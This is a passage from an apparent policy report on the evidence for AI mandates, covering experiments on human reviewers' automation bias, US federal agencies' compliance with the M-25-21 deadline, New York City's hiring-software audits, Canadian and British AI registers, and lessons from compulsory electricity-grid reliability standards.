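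The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans more weakly. A "fair" version left out both. 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. Some had help from the fair AI, some from the generic AI and some from neither, and their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done. The researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

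Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI turned it into a preference for men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, so neither the warning nor their experience protected applicants.

But even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, these reviewers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by following either AI. The AI's influence was weak, but over many decisions it was enough to reverse which gender they favoured.

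An inspector who finds that reviewers often overrule a system therefore hasn't shown that they are removing its bias. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the full report on the experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the final decisions that people make with AI rather than testing the AI alone. That seems right, and for a bank it would mean comparing approvals both before and after the loan officer's decision.

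The sums and the repayment game were much simpler than real jobs and loans, and no applicant's career was at stake. Thirteen participants later took part in interviews and workshops. They tended to put their employer's interests above their own views of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been correct, a problem real loan officers also have when they refuse someone.

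#### Newer experiments

No published study appears to have repeated the Joint Research Centre's experiment with a current AI model. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. In that study, 528 people used simulated language models to help them choose between equally qualified male job candidates of different races. Participants with no AI or a neutral one chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). When the AI was biased, participants picked the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, according to *BiasLab* (2026).

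These people followed the AI far more closely than the European professionals did. The candidates' equal qualifications may explain much of the difference, because a reviewer with no other reason to prefer either one can use the AI's advice as a tie-breaker. Real applicants for a loan or a benefit are rarely this evenly matched, so 90% is probably too high for most offices. But close cases do occur, and a biased recommendation is hardest to notice in them.

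Showing reviewers that an AI may be biased could make their decisions fairer. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people without legal expertise to make parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias. Their decisions showed less ethnic and sex bias with the chart than when they worked alone. But the researchers had balanced the simulated advice between groups, so the advice itself may have made the decisions fairer. Adding the chart improved fairness only marginally over the advice alone. The chart's bias figures were also random, so the experiment doesn't show whether a chart would help people correct an AI that really was biased.

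Small changes to a reviewer's workload can also affect how many mistakes they catch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Half of them had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. That half missed more errors but rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others). A bonus for the most accurate reviewers made no difference, though it was less than £1.

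An agency that makes caseworkers explain their decisions only when they disagree with a fraud score may therefore discourage them from clearing people. It could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of all cases, so that agreeing and disagreeing would involve the same extra work.

The kind of error mattered even more than the workload. Beck and colleagues found that reviewers caught 82% of simple slips, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that could be recognised only by understanding the task's rules. Robodebt's income averaging was a mistake of the second kind, so checking the arithmetic of individual debts would not have revealed it.

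*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied medical experts who examined tissue samples with AI help. In 38 of 560 assessments, the expert gave up a correct judgement because the AI was wrong, and in 29 the AI corrected the expert's mistake. The 38 cases are about 7% of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so the rate when the AI was wrong must have been higher.

Medicine also provides the best trials with real language models. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials with doctors. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnosis. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. In the third, from 2026, two ways of working with AI both improved diagnosis compared with ordinary reference material. None of the trials showed that a doctor with AI reliably did better than the AI alone.

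A required human review might therefore make a very accurate system slightly less accurate overall. It could still be worthwhile if the reviewer catches the most damaging errors, or if people are entitled to have someone answer for a decision. But a lawmaker can't assume that adding a reviewer makes decisions more accurate or less biased. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in its section on automation bias, concludes that excessive trust in automated advice varies with the task, the interface and people's accountability. The obvious response is to test the system together with the people who will use it.

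### Impact assessments and documentation

No controlled experiment appears to have tested whether requiring an impact assessment or other document changes what developers build. This is a serious gap, since so much of the AI Act and the White House memorandum consists of such requirements.

In the closest study, a classroom exercise described in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023), 38 students played roles such as product manager and completed an impact assessment of an imagined generative AI system. Questionnaires before and after the exercise gave preliminary evidence that it changed how the students saw the system's risks and experts' responsibility for them. But the students did not build anything, and they had no commercial reason to ignore a problem they found.

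Prompting people to think about ethical concerns may also matter more than the document used to do it. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024), a review of how documentation might change developers' practice, notes that people without any documentation often recognised similar ethical concerns once a researcher prompted them. A short conversation with a sceptical colleague might therefore achieve much of what a long form does, although it would leave no record for an auditor.

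A government could run the missing experiment fairly easily by choosing at random which agencies have to start their impact assessments this year and which start next year. Outsiders who don't know which group an agency is in would then test both groups' software. Counting completed assessments would not be enough, for the same reason that counting inspections misled people in Gujarat.

### Applying the results to AI

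The Gujarat audits worked because engineers could return to the same chimney, measure the pollutant again and compare the result with a legal limit, so they could tell whether an auditor's verdict of "compliant" was correct. Where the law sets no limit on wrong flags from a fraud-scoring system, an auditor can report the error rates honestly and the provider can still call them acceptable. Better incentives might make AI audits more truthful, but the fall in pollution in Gujarat also depended on a regulator with clear grounds to punish the worst plants.

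Measuring the harm is the other difficulty, and it differs between sectors:

- **Face matching** is the easiest to check. A second laboratory can run the same software on photographs of known people, provided they are as poor as the ones police really use.
- **Fraud scores** are harder, because an agency normally investigates only the claims the score flags. To find out how much fraud it misses, investigators must also check a random sample of the other claims.
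- **Credit scores** are harder still, because a bank has no repayment records for the people it refused.
- **Grid software** fails too rarely for an experiment to count disasters. Researchers could count smaller faults or failures in simulations instead, but they would have to assume that these predict the large ones.

Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so plants could switch on their pollution controls for the day. An AI provider could similarly give the auditor a better version of its system than customers get, and software is easier to change than a factory. As an unannounced spot check, a second assessor could send test cases through an ordinary customer's account and compare the answers with those in the audit report.

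Benefits offices look like the best place to start, because they handle enough cases to reveal fairly small effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 7.5% to 6% in the share of honest claimants wrongly flagged, researchers testing an independent audit would need about 4,400 honest claimants in each group. They would need more if they assigned whole agencies to the audit, because everyone at one agency faces the same software. Investigators would also have to examine every claim in the sample properly, whether or not the software had flagged it, so the experiment would place some burden on honest people.

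## How agencies and firms have complied with AI mandates

Several AI mandates have been in force long enough for outsiders to check whether organisations comply. No government introduced one as an experiment, so the evidence comes from public registers, official auditors and journalists. This evidence usually shows whether an agency completed a form, and less often whether it did the work the form describes. Organisations have avoided their duties by ignoring them, by deciding that the rules do not cover a system, and by completing the paperwork with little testing to support it.

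### The federal deadline of 3 April 2026

The White House memorandum M-25-21 gave US federal agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply its minimum practices to high-impact AI systems or stop using them. Agencies must also publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year, so outsiders can see what each one claims to have done. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters at FedScoop, a government-technology news site, contacted 28 agencies and read their updated inventories.

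| Agency | Position soon after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact systems; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Said it had met every requirement and had paused or ended any use that did not; listed one high-impact system |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, but listed its monitoring as unfinished and its independent review as not done |
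| State | Retired one high-impact system; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact systems as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Reclassified one system; its one deployed high-impact system did not yet meet all the requirements |
| General Services Administration | Published its inventory late and without risk levels |
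| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Posted no update and did not reply |

The VA had far more to do than the other agencies that posted updates. Its 90 systems include software that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast examinations. Completing nine fields for each system takes considerable administrative work, but the inventory doesn't show how thoroughly anyone tested the software. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's safeguards were in place, but its inventory listed two of them as incomplete.

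The five departments with no update may have followed some of the practices without saying so publicly. But FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reported that several Justice Department agencies had not finished their assessments as the deadline approached. Homeland Security had a stronger reason for delay than most, because a partial government shutdown had limited its work for more than 50 days. However, it had a year's notice, and many of the practices resemble those in a Biden administration memo of March 2024.

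M-25-21 imposes no fine, and FedScoop's survey mentions no case of the White House budget office (OMB) ordering an agency to switch off a system. Whether an agency stopped using a non-compliant system, as required, therefore seems to have depended on its own willingness to enforce the rule.

Agencies rarely used the memo's waivers from required practices. FedScoop reported that most agencies' inventories didn't mention waivers, and that the Department of Energy was one of the few agencies with one in use. The department had waived the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it had also classified the tool as not high-impact, so the waiver was presumably unnecessary. Agencies have little reason to ask for a waiver, which must be confirmed every year, when they can exempt a system from all the required practices by deciding that it isn't high-impact.

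### Reclassified systems

Some reclassifications look reasonable. The Energy Department's two reclassified systems were Microsoft's Copilot assistant and a companion tool for building assistants, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the EPA's was a records-management system. An office assistant that drafts emails isn't normally the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. The agencies may have been too cautious the first time. Applying the full set of practices to such tools would also take staff away from more dangerous systems.

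The argument is harder to accept at Homeland Security, where law enforcement was the most common use of AI in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* counted 238 uses in the department's inventory. The department classed 55 as high-impact and 134 as not high-impact. The other 49 fell into categories that M-25-21 presumes to be high-impact, but officials decided they weren't. They thus ruled out nearly half of the 104 uses that were either classed or presumed to be high-impact.

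This habit is older than M-25-21. In 2024, under the previous rules, the department first classified 33% of its AI uses as affecting safety or rights, then reduced the share to 20%, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*. Several of the downgraded tools were used in immigration work.

One of the 49 is ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to find people it may deport. It uses generative AI to extract information from criminal records and warrants, FedScoop reported in January. The department justifies the lower classification by saying that ELITE only extracts addresses and that officers review the leads before deciding what to do.

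Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this defence a fallacy. Froude works for Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, and is openly hostile to the department's immigration policy, but other sources support the criticism. Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact even when a person oversees the decision, and in the European experiment with hiring and banking professionals, people who made the final choice still absorbed some of the AI's bias. An officer who confirms that an address is correct also hasn't checked whether the tool drew attention to the right person.

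ELITE retrieves addresses but, according to Froude, also maps possible targets in an area, so it may influence where officers go. The department could reply that officers have always searched files for addresses, and that a faster search doesn't change who makes the decision. That would be a fair point about a tool that only retrieved the address of a person an officer had already chosen, but it is weaker for ELITE.

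### Homeland Security after the deadline

Homeland Security updated its inventory in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the new version with January's. The department had completed most of the missing risk-management sections, but it had also changed the status of several systems:

- Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguards it had previously listed.
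- The department downgraded a visa database that uses face recognition to detect fraud. It explained that the database works as an advanced search function and is not a principal basis for any decision.
- ICE moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot", although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. It deleted the safeguard fields, all of which had read "in-progress".
- ICE listed a translation tool as deployed and gave a start date of June 2025. January's inventory had described the tool as not yet in use.
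- The Transportation Security Administration upgraded a screening tool called Answer Engine to high-impact and filled in its safeguards, but marked the appeal process as not applicable.

The licence-plate reader shows that an agency can avoid the deadline without claiming that a system is harmless. Limited pilots are exempt from M-25-21's practices, although agencies should still apply them where practicable. ICE gave no reason for the change, so it is unclear whether the agency had reduced the tool's use or only relabelled it. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, was more troubled by the travellers' identity tool, because Customs and Border Protection had apparently done the required work and then removed the evidence.

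The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, was more favourable about the January version, finding in February that it contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). This was an improvement on 2023, when GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 out of 20 agencies. Homeland Security submitted a new list in response, but GAO still found gaps.

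In October, however, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. The two assessments conflict less than they appear to. GAO checked whether the January entries contained the required information, and the department later deleted some of it. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford also asked whether the public could use the entries to judge a system's risks, which is a much harder test to pass.

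The entry for Mobile Fortify, an app that ICE officers use to identify people from a photograph of their face, is complete but almost uninformative. ICE put the app into operation in May 2025, and FedScoop reported in January 2026 that its impact assessment was still unfinished. By the summer, EconoTimes notes, the department had answered the question about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights by stating that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established". It gave no results or error rate. According to the entry, ICE does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which Customs and Border Protection operates. A mandate for deployers is of limited use if the deployer can say that another agency is responsible for testing and that agency publishes no test results either.

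Inventories can also omit systems entirely. The department's inspector general found that the department had 66 AI uses on its internal list that it had left out of its public one without a formal justification, EconoTimes reports. At the Justice Department, the FBI's senior AI official said that the bureau had 139 approved uses, more than double the number in its public inventory, FedScoop reported. Some of the missing uses may qualify for an exemption, for instance on national security grounds. But a compliance rate calculated from the public list excludes the systems about which least is known.

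#### A power to waive the department's own rules

A new Homeland Security directive on AI, which took effect in September 2026, lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). One ban covers improper large-scale surveillance or tracking of individuals. In the same month, ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that would allow it to monitor a million people and identify possible crime or fraud in advance.

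Bowman objects that the officer can grant a waiver without review by the department's privacy and civil-rights staff and without telling Congress or the public, and that waivers never have to expire. The directive does require waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy. This appears to mean that any waiver of M-25-21's minimum practices must still meet M-25-21's conditions, and that the new power matters most where the department's own rules go further, as the surveillance ban does. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center for Justice doubts that the consistency requirement will restrain anyone, because a capable official could explain away most conflicts with other policies.

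ICE said it would assess any AI used under the contract for consistency with the directive. The news reports don't describe any case of the chief AI officer using the new power, so for now it shows a weakness in the rules but not a breach.

### Missing test records and too few reviewers

In September 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reported on high-impact AI at the US tax agency (IRS). Of five cases it examined, one had documents describing how staff had tested the data, and the other four had no testing documentation, according to *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026).

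IRS staff told the inspectors that they had carried out the checks but had not made documenting them a priority. This may well be true. An unrecorded test is better than none, but nobody can repeat it when the data change, and an official who signs to accept a system's risks cannot review it. Five cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is across the government.

The IRS agreed with the recommendations and said it had already implemented the one on data quality. It set a new date for its impact assessments only after an inspector general's review, promising to complete them for the high-impact systems in use as of November 2026. Some of those systems had therefore apparently run without a completed assessment for months after the April deadline.

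Human oversight may become harder to maintain than the paperwork. An agency can complete an impact assessment once and update it occasionally, but the staff time needed to review an AI system's work rises with every case. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security official at the Department of Agriculture, said in October that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would let AI agents work unsupervised only with minimal privileges, good risk management and continuous monitoring of the network.

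Ajay Phogat, a technology adviser at Customs and Border Protection, disagreed at the same event and compared AI to a gun handed to a child. Rojas seems to have had IT work in mind, where an agent's mistake might be easy to reverse. The same staff shortage would be more serious in the food-assistance programme that the department also runs. An office that has lost a third of its caseworkers can still have a person review every case by shortening each review, and its inventory entry for human oversight wouldn't change.

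### New York City's audits of hiring software

The longest record of any compulsory AI audit comes from hiring, which is outside the four sectors this report covers. New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Under the law, employers may use certain automated tools to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tools before using them.

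The published summaries mostly consist of selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women to the next stage, the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

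The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, or examine whether the people the tool selects go on to do the job well. An auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same product. This helps when each has few applicants, but the combined results can look fair even if one employer's are much worse.

Few employers have published the required audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

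The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. The city's rules cover only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and they define this narrowly. For example, a score counts if the employer relies on it alone or gives it more weight than any other criterion. Each employer decides whether its tool meets the definition and doesn't have to announce the decision. A missing audit could therefore mean that the employer uses no such tool, uses one it considers exempt, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

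Employers also have a financial reason to choose the narrow reading. The maximum penalty is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, though each day of use counts as a separate violation. A published ratio of 0.6 could give rejected candidates evidence for a discrimination lawsuit that would cost far more.

The city did little to detect violations. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists, and when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, operators misdirected 75% of them. The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible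 cases among the same companies.

The gap between one and 17 is a good reason to distrust compliance rates that come only from the enforcing authority. It also suggests that enforcement could improve fairly cheaply, because the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies as the department. A better definition would also help. If every large employer had to state whether it uses an automated tool and why it considers the tool exempt, failing to do so would at least be a clear violation.

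### Public registers in Canada and Britain

Canada published its first government-wide AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in it. The register gives each system's name, purpose, developer, main users and stage of development, and indicates whether it draws on collections of personal information. According to the register, Microsoft supplies 46 of the systems, government employees are the main users of 86%, and 44% are still in development.

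The register contains much less about how people use the systems. Few entries mention staff training, many describe no errors or limits, and nearly a quarter don't specify what data the system uses. Das and colleagues give the example of a border-agency tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods by searching 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system in the register. The entry contains almost nothing about how officers interpret a flag, so a traveller who is stopped can't tell whether the flag was only a suggestion or automatically triggered a search.

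The register has no entry named Chinook, a tool that immigration officials use to process visa and permit applications and that lawyers and researchers have criticised for years. Officials may have listed it under another name, which applicants may not know to look for, or decided that it isn't AI. Only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations appear in the register, though some of the others may have nothing to report.

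Das and colleagues also found few completed Algorithmic Impact Assessments, the scored questionnaires that Canada's directive requires. They cite an earlier count in which only 4% of 303 automated government tools had a published assessment. This figure is worrying, but it isn't a rate of non-compliance, because the directive covers only administrative decisions about people. A chatbot that summarises documents for staff, for example, may not need an assessment. Calculating the rate of non-compliance would require determining which tools fall under the directive, and the register often gives too little detail for that.

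The study has its own limits. One researcher did the initial coding of the entries, and the team settled disagreements by discussion but did not measure how consistently different people would have coded the same text. The team also read only the register, so it could have missed departments that train their officers very well but do not mention it because the form has no field for training.

The British government has a similar scheme, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies describe the algorithmic tools that influence decisions about the public. In February 2024 it made the standard compulsory for central government departments, through policy rather than statute. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee noted in March 2025 that departments and other bodies had published only 33 records by that January. They have published more since, but the slow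 start is unsurprising because departments face no penalty for publishing nothing.

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke et al., 2026) assessed 135 countries and found that only 18% require disclosure of the government's own algorithmic systems, the lowest figure for any policy it examined. Some framework on AI transparency in general exists in 58% of the countries. Governments may be more willing to demand openness from companies than to practise it, though many of these frameworks aren't binding on companies either.

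The index, whose data run to September 2025, names Canada as one of three notable examples of disclosure rules. Canada's rules have produced so few published assessments that the 18% probably overstates how often people can find out what software their government uses. Across all the policy areas they studied, Adams and colleagues found signs of implementation in 55% of the cases where a framework was active.

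### Withdrawn systems and better tests

The VA withdrew four high-impact AI systems, and the Department of Labor says it paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. By July, Homeland Security had retired four systems, three of them high-impact. One was an ICE tool for screening job applicants' CVs that had been in use for only a few months.

Another was ICE's Hurricane Score, which had been in use since 2019. It rated people awaiting immigration proceedings from one to five on how likely they seemed to abscond. According to Lawfare, one of its inputs was the level of monitoring a person was already under. Someone under close supervision was more likely to receive a high score, which could justify even closer supervision. A reviewer would have had a good chance of spotting this loop in an impact assessment that listed the inputs.

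ICE retired the Hurricane Score in the months around the deadline, but FedScoop reports no official reason, so the mandate may not have been the cause. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, guesses that the tool didn't help ICE as intended. Agencies also drop software because a contract ends or a newer product arrives. A withdrawn system is only weak evidence that a mandate had an effect unless the agency explains the withdrawal, and M-25-21 could easily require such an explanation.

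A 2024 GAO review of how the Department of Homeland Security used AI for cybersecurity is the clearest case of an outside review changing an agency's practice. The department had listed two such systems, but one was not AI. The other looks for personal information in reports about cyber threats, so that the department doesn't share it unnecessarily. GAO compared the department's management of this system with 11 practices from GAO's own accountability framework. The department had fully implemented four and partly implemented five. It had not documented the sources of the development data or assessed their reliability.

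GAO made eight recommendations, and the department had carried out all of them by January 2025. Several produced only documents, but staff also began to measure the rate of false detections, test the system with a representative range of names and numbers, and monitor its performance on a schedule. According to GAO's records, the department introduced some of these measures in response to its recommendations, so the evidence that oversight changed practice is much stronger than for the Hurricane Score. GAO cannot impose fines, but it gave each task to a named official, checked the results and published whether the official had finished. The April deadline had no such follow-up on individual systems, which may partly explain why so many entries were still marked "in progress" or had disappeared.

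Even here, nobody measured whether the system now exposes less personal information, and nobody measured a comparable effect for any other mandate in this record. Retiring the Hurricane Score may have spared some people unnecessary supervision, or officers may have replaced it with harsher judgements of their own. Finding out would require ICE to publish how many people it supervised closely before and after the score was retired, and how many of them absconded. For Mobile Fortify, the equivalent figure would be the number of people officers stopped or detained because of a wrong match.

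New York came closest to collecting this kind of evidence, because its audits record how often a tool selects people from each group, and employers must repeat them every year. If most large employers published their own figures, researchers could see whether the gaps between groups narrowed over time and compare them with gaps in cities without such a law. But researchers have only 18 audits from 391 employers, and some auditors can pool several companies' data, so they can't yet tell whether the law has made hiring fairer.

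## Compulsory standards in electricity, banking and aviation

No AI mandate is ten years old, so nobody knows how one performs over decades. Safety regimes in electricity, banking and aviation have longer records. The American electricity grid moved from voluntary to compulsory standards in 2007. US bank regulators have relied since 2011 on guidance that falls somewhere between voluntary and compulsory, and American pilots have voluntarily reported their own mistakes since 1976.

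### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power, some for up to four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) put the cost to the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion.

The failure began at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. Its alarm software stopped working soon after 14:14, and its operators didn't notice. Starting at 15:05, three high-voltage lines failed because they touched trees the company had not cut back. Each failure pushed more current onto the remaining lines. At 15:05 the network could still have survived any one of more than 800 possible faults, so operators with working alarms would have had about an hour to act. Shortly after 16:10, the failure spread across the region within minutes.

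The grid already had safety rules, written by an industry body called the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), but compliance was voluntary. NERC found that the rules were broken seven times that day, four times by FirstEnergy and three times by the regional organisations that were supposed to oversee the network.

The Task Force found that NERC's audits were irregular and that companies that failed them did not have to fix the problems. NERC depended on dues from the industry it oversaw for its $13 million budget, much as Gujarat's pollution auditors depended on the factories. Some of the rules were also too vague to enforce, and none set requirements for trimming trees. Adding fines to the existing rules would therefore not have addressed the overgrown trees that caused all three line failures.

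The inquiry's first recommendation was to make the standards compulsory, with penalties. Its second was to fund NERC through a charge on electricity transmission, so that it no longer depended on the companies' dues.

### From voluntary rules to fines

NERC's board had already approved draft legislation in February 1999, with broad industry support, according to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025), a history by two lawyers at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Congress considered several bills that included the draft but passed none until the blackout created enough political pressure. President Bush signed the Energy Policy Act on 8 August 2005.

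Under the Act, NERC (now a corporation) drafts standards with the industry, and FERC approves them or sends them back. FERC can also order NERC to write a standard on a particular problem. Regional bodies carry out most of the audits. Electricity users ultimately pay for the system. NERC's annual budget has since grown to more than $100 million.

FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007) approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC proposed. In a follow-up order, FERC (2007) noted that 56 of the 83 needed significant improvement. FERC still made them enforceable from 18 June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day, according to NERC's *Milestones*.

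The EU postponed its high-risk duties because the technical standards were late, whereas FERC started with imperfect standards. FERC could do this because companies had worked with earlier versions for decades. European providers have no comparable rulebook for fraud scores, so the American example only partly undermines the argument for delay, though it does show that a regulator can enforce a standard while improving it.

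#### The cost of treating every violation alike

Companies and auditors reported more than 1,200 violations in 2008. FERC at first required a full file on each one, including a settlement agreement, the original evidence and a formal plan to correct the problem, even if the breach was trivial and carried no fine. A backlog soon built up. In October 2009 NERC sent FERC 564 proposed penalties against 140 organisations in a single filing, mostly for older and relatively minor breaches.

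NERC then moved towards risk-based enforcement. Companies with good internal controls can now record minor breaches themselves, and auditors spend more time on the organisations that could do the most damage. FERC accepted much of this, but in 2017 it refused to let NERC stop publishing the self-recorded breaches, and in 2022 it refused to drop the minimum frequency of audits for the most important operators. An AI authority would probably face the same backlog if it demanded a full investigation of every missing form. Publishing minor breaches makes it harder for an organisation to remove an awkward entry unnoticed, as US agencies have done with their AI inventories.

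Some penalties were large, such as the $25 million that Florida Power & Light agreed to pay over a blackout in February 2008. But most cases end in a settlement. First and Faugust count 1,025 violations in one public category from 2011 to 2020, of which only 44 did not involve a settlement.

#### Did the grid become more reliable?

Opinions differ on whether compulsory standards have made the electricity grid more reliable, and there is little evidence. Huntoon, an energy lawyer who has represented large power companies, argues that the standards have had "little measurable impact on reliability" and that standards can prevent relatively few outages. Speakers at a 2017 FERC meeting thought that a decade of compulsory standards had improved reliability but that FERC should remove unnecessary rules, according to *North American Electric Reliability Corp. (NERC)*, a news page of the trade publication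 RTO Insider. RTO Insider's *ERO Insider* also reports that NERC found the grid highly reliable, with measures such as the rate of faulty operations by protective equipment stable or improving. NERC has an interest in that conclusion, and the trend alone doesn't show how much is due to the standards and how much to better equipment.

The absence of another blackout on the scale of 2003 is weak evidence that the standards work. The previous Northeast blackout of similar reach was in 1965, 38 years earlier. If such blackouts happened at random once every 38 years on average, the chance of having none between June 2007 and the end of 2026 would be about 60% even if the standards had no effect.

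The Texas blackouts of February 2021 show that compulsory standards protect people only from the dangers they cover. Extreme cold disabled power plants and gas supplies, more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost electricity, and more than 200 people died. The compulsory standards in force did not require power plants to prepare for such cold. Federal investigators had recommended that plants do so after a similar freeze in 2011, and NERC had responded with a voluntary guideline. Compulsory cold-weather standards took effect only in 2023.

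FERC itself seems unsatisfied with the evidence, since in 2024 it ordered NERC to develop better measures of how well its standards and enforcement programmes were working. If a regulator with 17 years of data on voltages and outages still needs better measures, AI regulators should decide what to measure before their duties begin.

### Letting companies decide what was critical

NERC's first compulsory cybersecurity standards had a loophole much like the ones in AI law. They applied only to equipment that mattered to "critical assets", such as important power stations, and each company used its own risk assessment to decide whether it had any critical assets.

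In April 2009 NERC's chief security officer wrote to the industry that only 31% of the separate companies that responded to a survey had identified even one critical asset (Assante 2009, *Critical Cyber Asset Identification*). The figure was 29% among companies that owned or operated power stations and below 63% among owners of transmission lines.

Some of these answers were probably right, because many of the companies were small. Assante also offered a more innocent explanation than evasion. Engineers design the grid to survive the loss of any single large component, so they were used to thinking that no one power station was critical. But a hacker could take control of many facilities at once and misuse them instead of just switching them off. Assante suggested that companies treat every asset as critical until they showed otherwise.

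When FERC (2009) approved the standards, it recognized the danger in giving companies significant discretion over what to protect, and told NERC to add an outside review of the companies' lists.

NERC eventually took away most of the discretion. FERC's *Proposed Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards, Version 4* (2011) records that NERC filed a new version of the standards in February 2011. That version introduced fixed criteria, but another replaced it before it took effect. Since 2016 companies have had to sort their systems into high, medium and low impact. For example, a control system that could quickly disable 1,500 megawatts of generation at one site is normally medium-impact, whatever its owner thinks of the risk. The rules now cover low-impact systems too, with lighter requirements.

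Fixed criteria can still encourage organisations to avoid stricter rules. The owner of a 2,000-megawatt power station can divide its controls so that no single system affects as much as 1,500 megawatts, which puts those systems in the low-impact category. But this also limits the damage that one hacked system can do, so avoiding the stricter rule this way makes the grid safer. Claimants would get no such benefit if a benefits agency avoided a duty by relabelling its fraud score as a search tool.

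An AI law could copy this by listing a fraud-scoring system as high-risk if it ranks more than a set number of people a year. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but an inspector could use the agency's records to check whether a system exceeds it. In the electricity sector, about seven years passed between Assante's letter and working criteria, which is a good reason to include criteria in an AI law from the start.

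### AI in grid control today

Grid operators mostly describe AI as an advisory tool. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the main Texas grid operator, discusses machine learning that gives control-room staff real-time information and recommendations. At a March 2026 talk for power companies, Texas RE (2026), which enforces NERC's standards in the region, likewise described AI as supporting human decisions. The American Public Power Association summarises a NERC white paper on AI in real-time operations, but that paper is not binding.

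NERC's compulsory standards apply to AI indirectly, by regulating the computers that run it and the operators who use it. They contain no separate test for AI models that help run the grid. Companies must protect important control systems from intruders and manage changes to them, whether or not those systems contain AI. Operators remain responsible for keeping the network within safe limits, even if they follow bad advice from a model.

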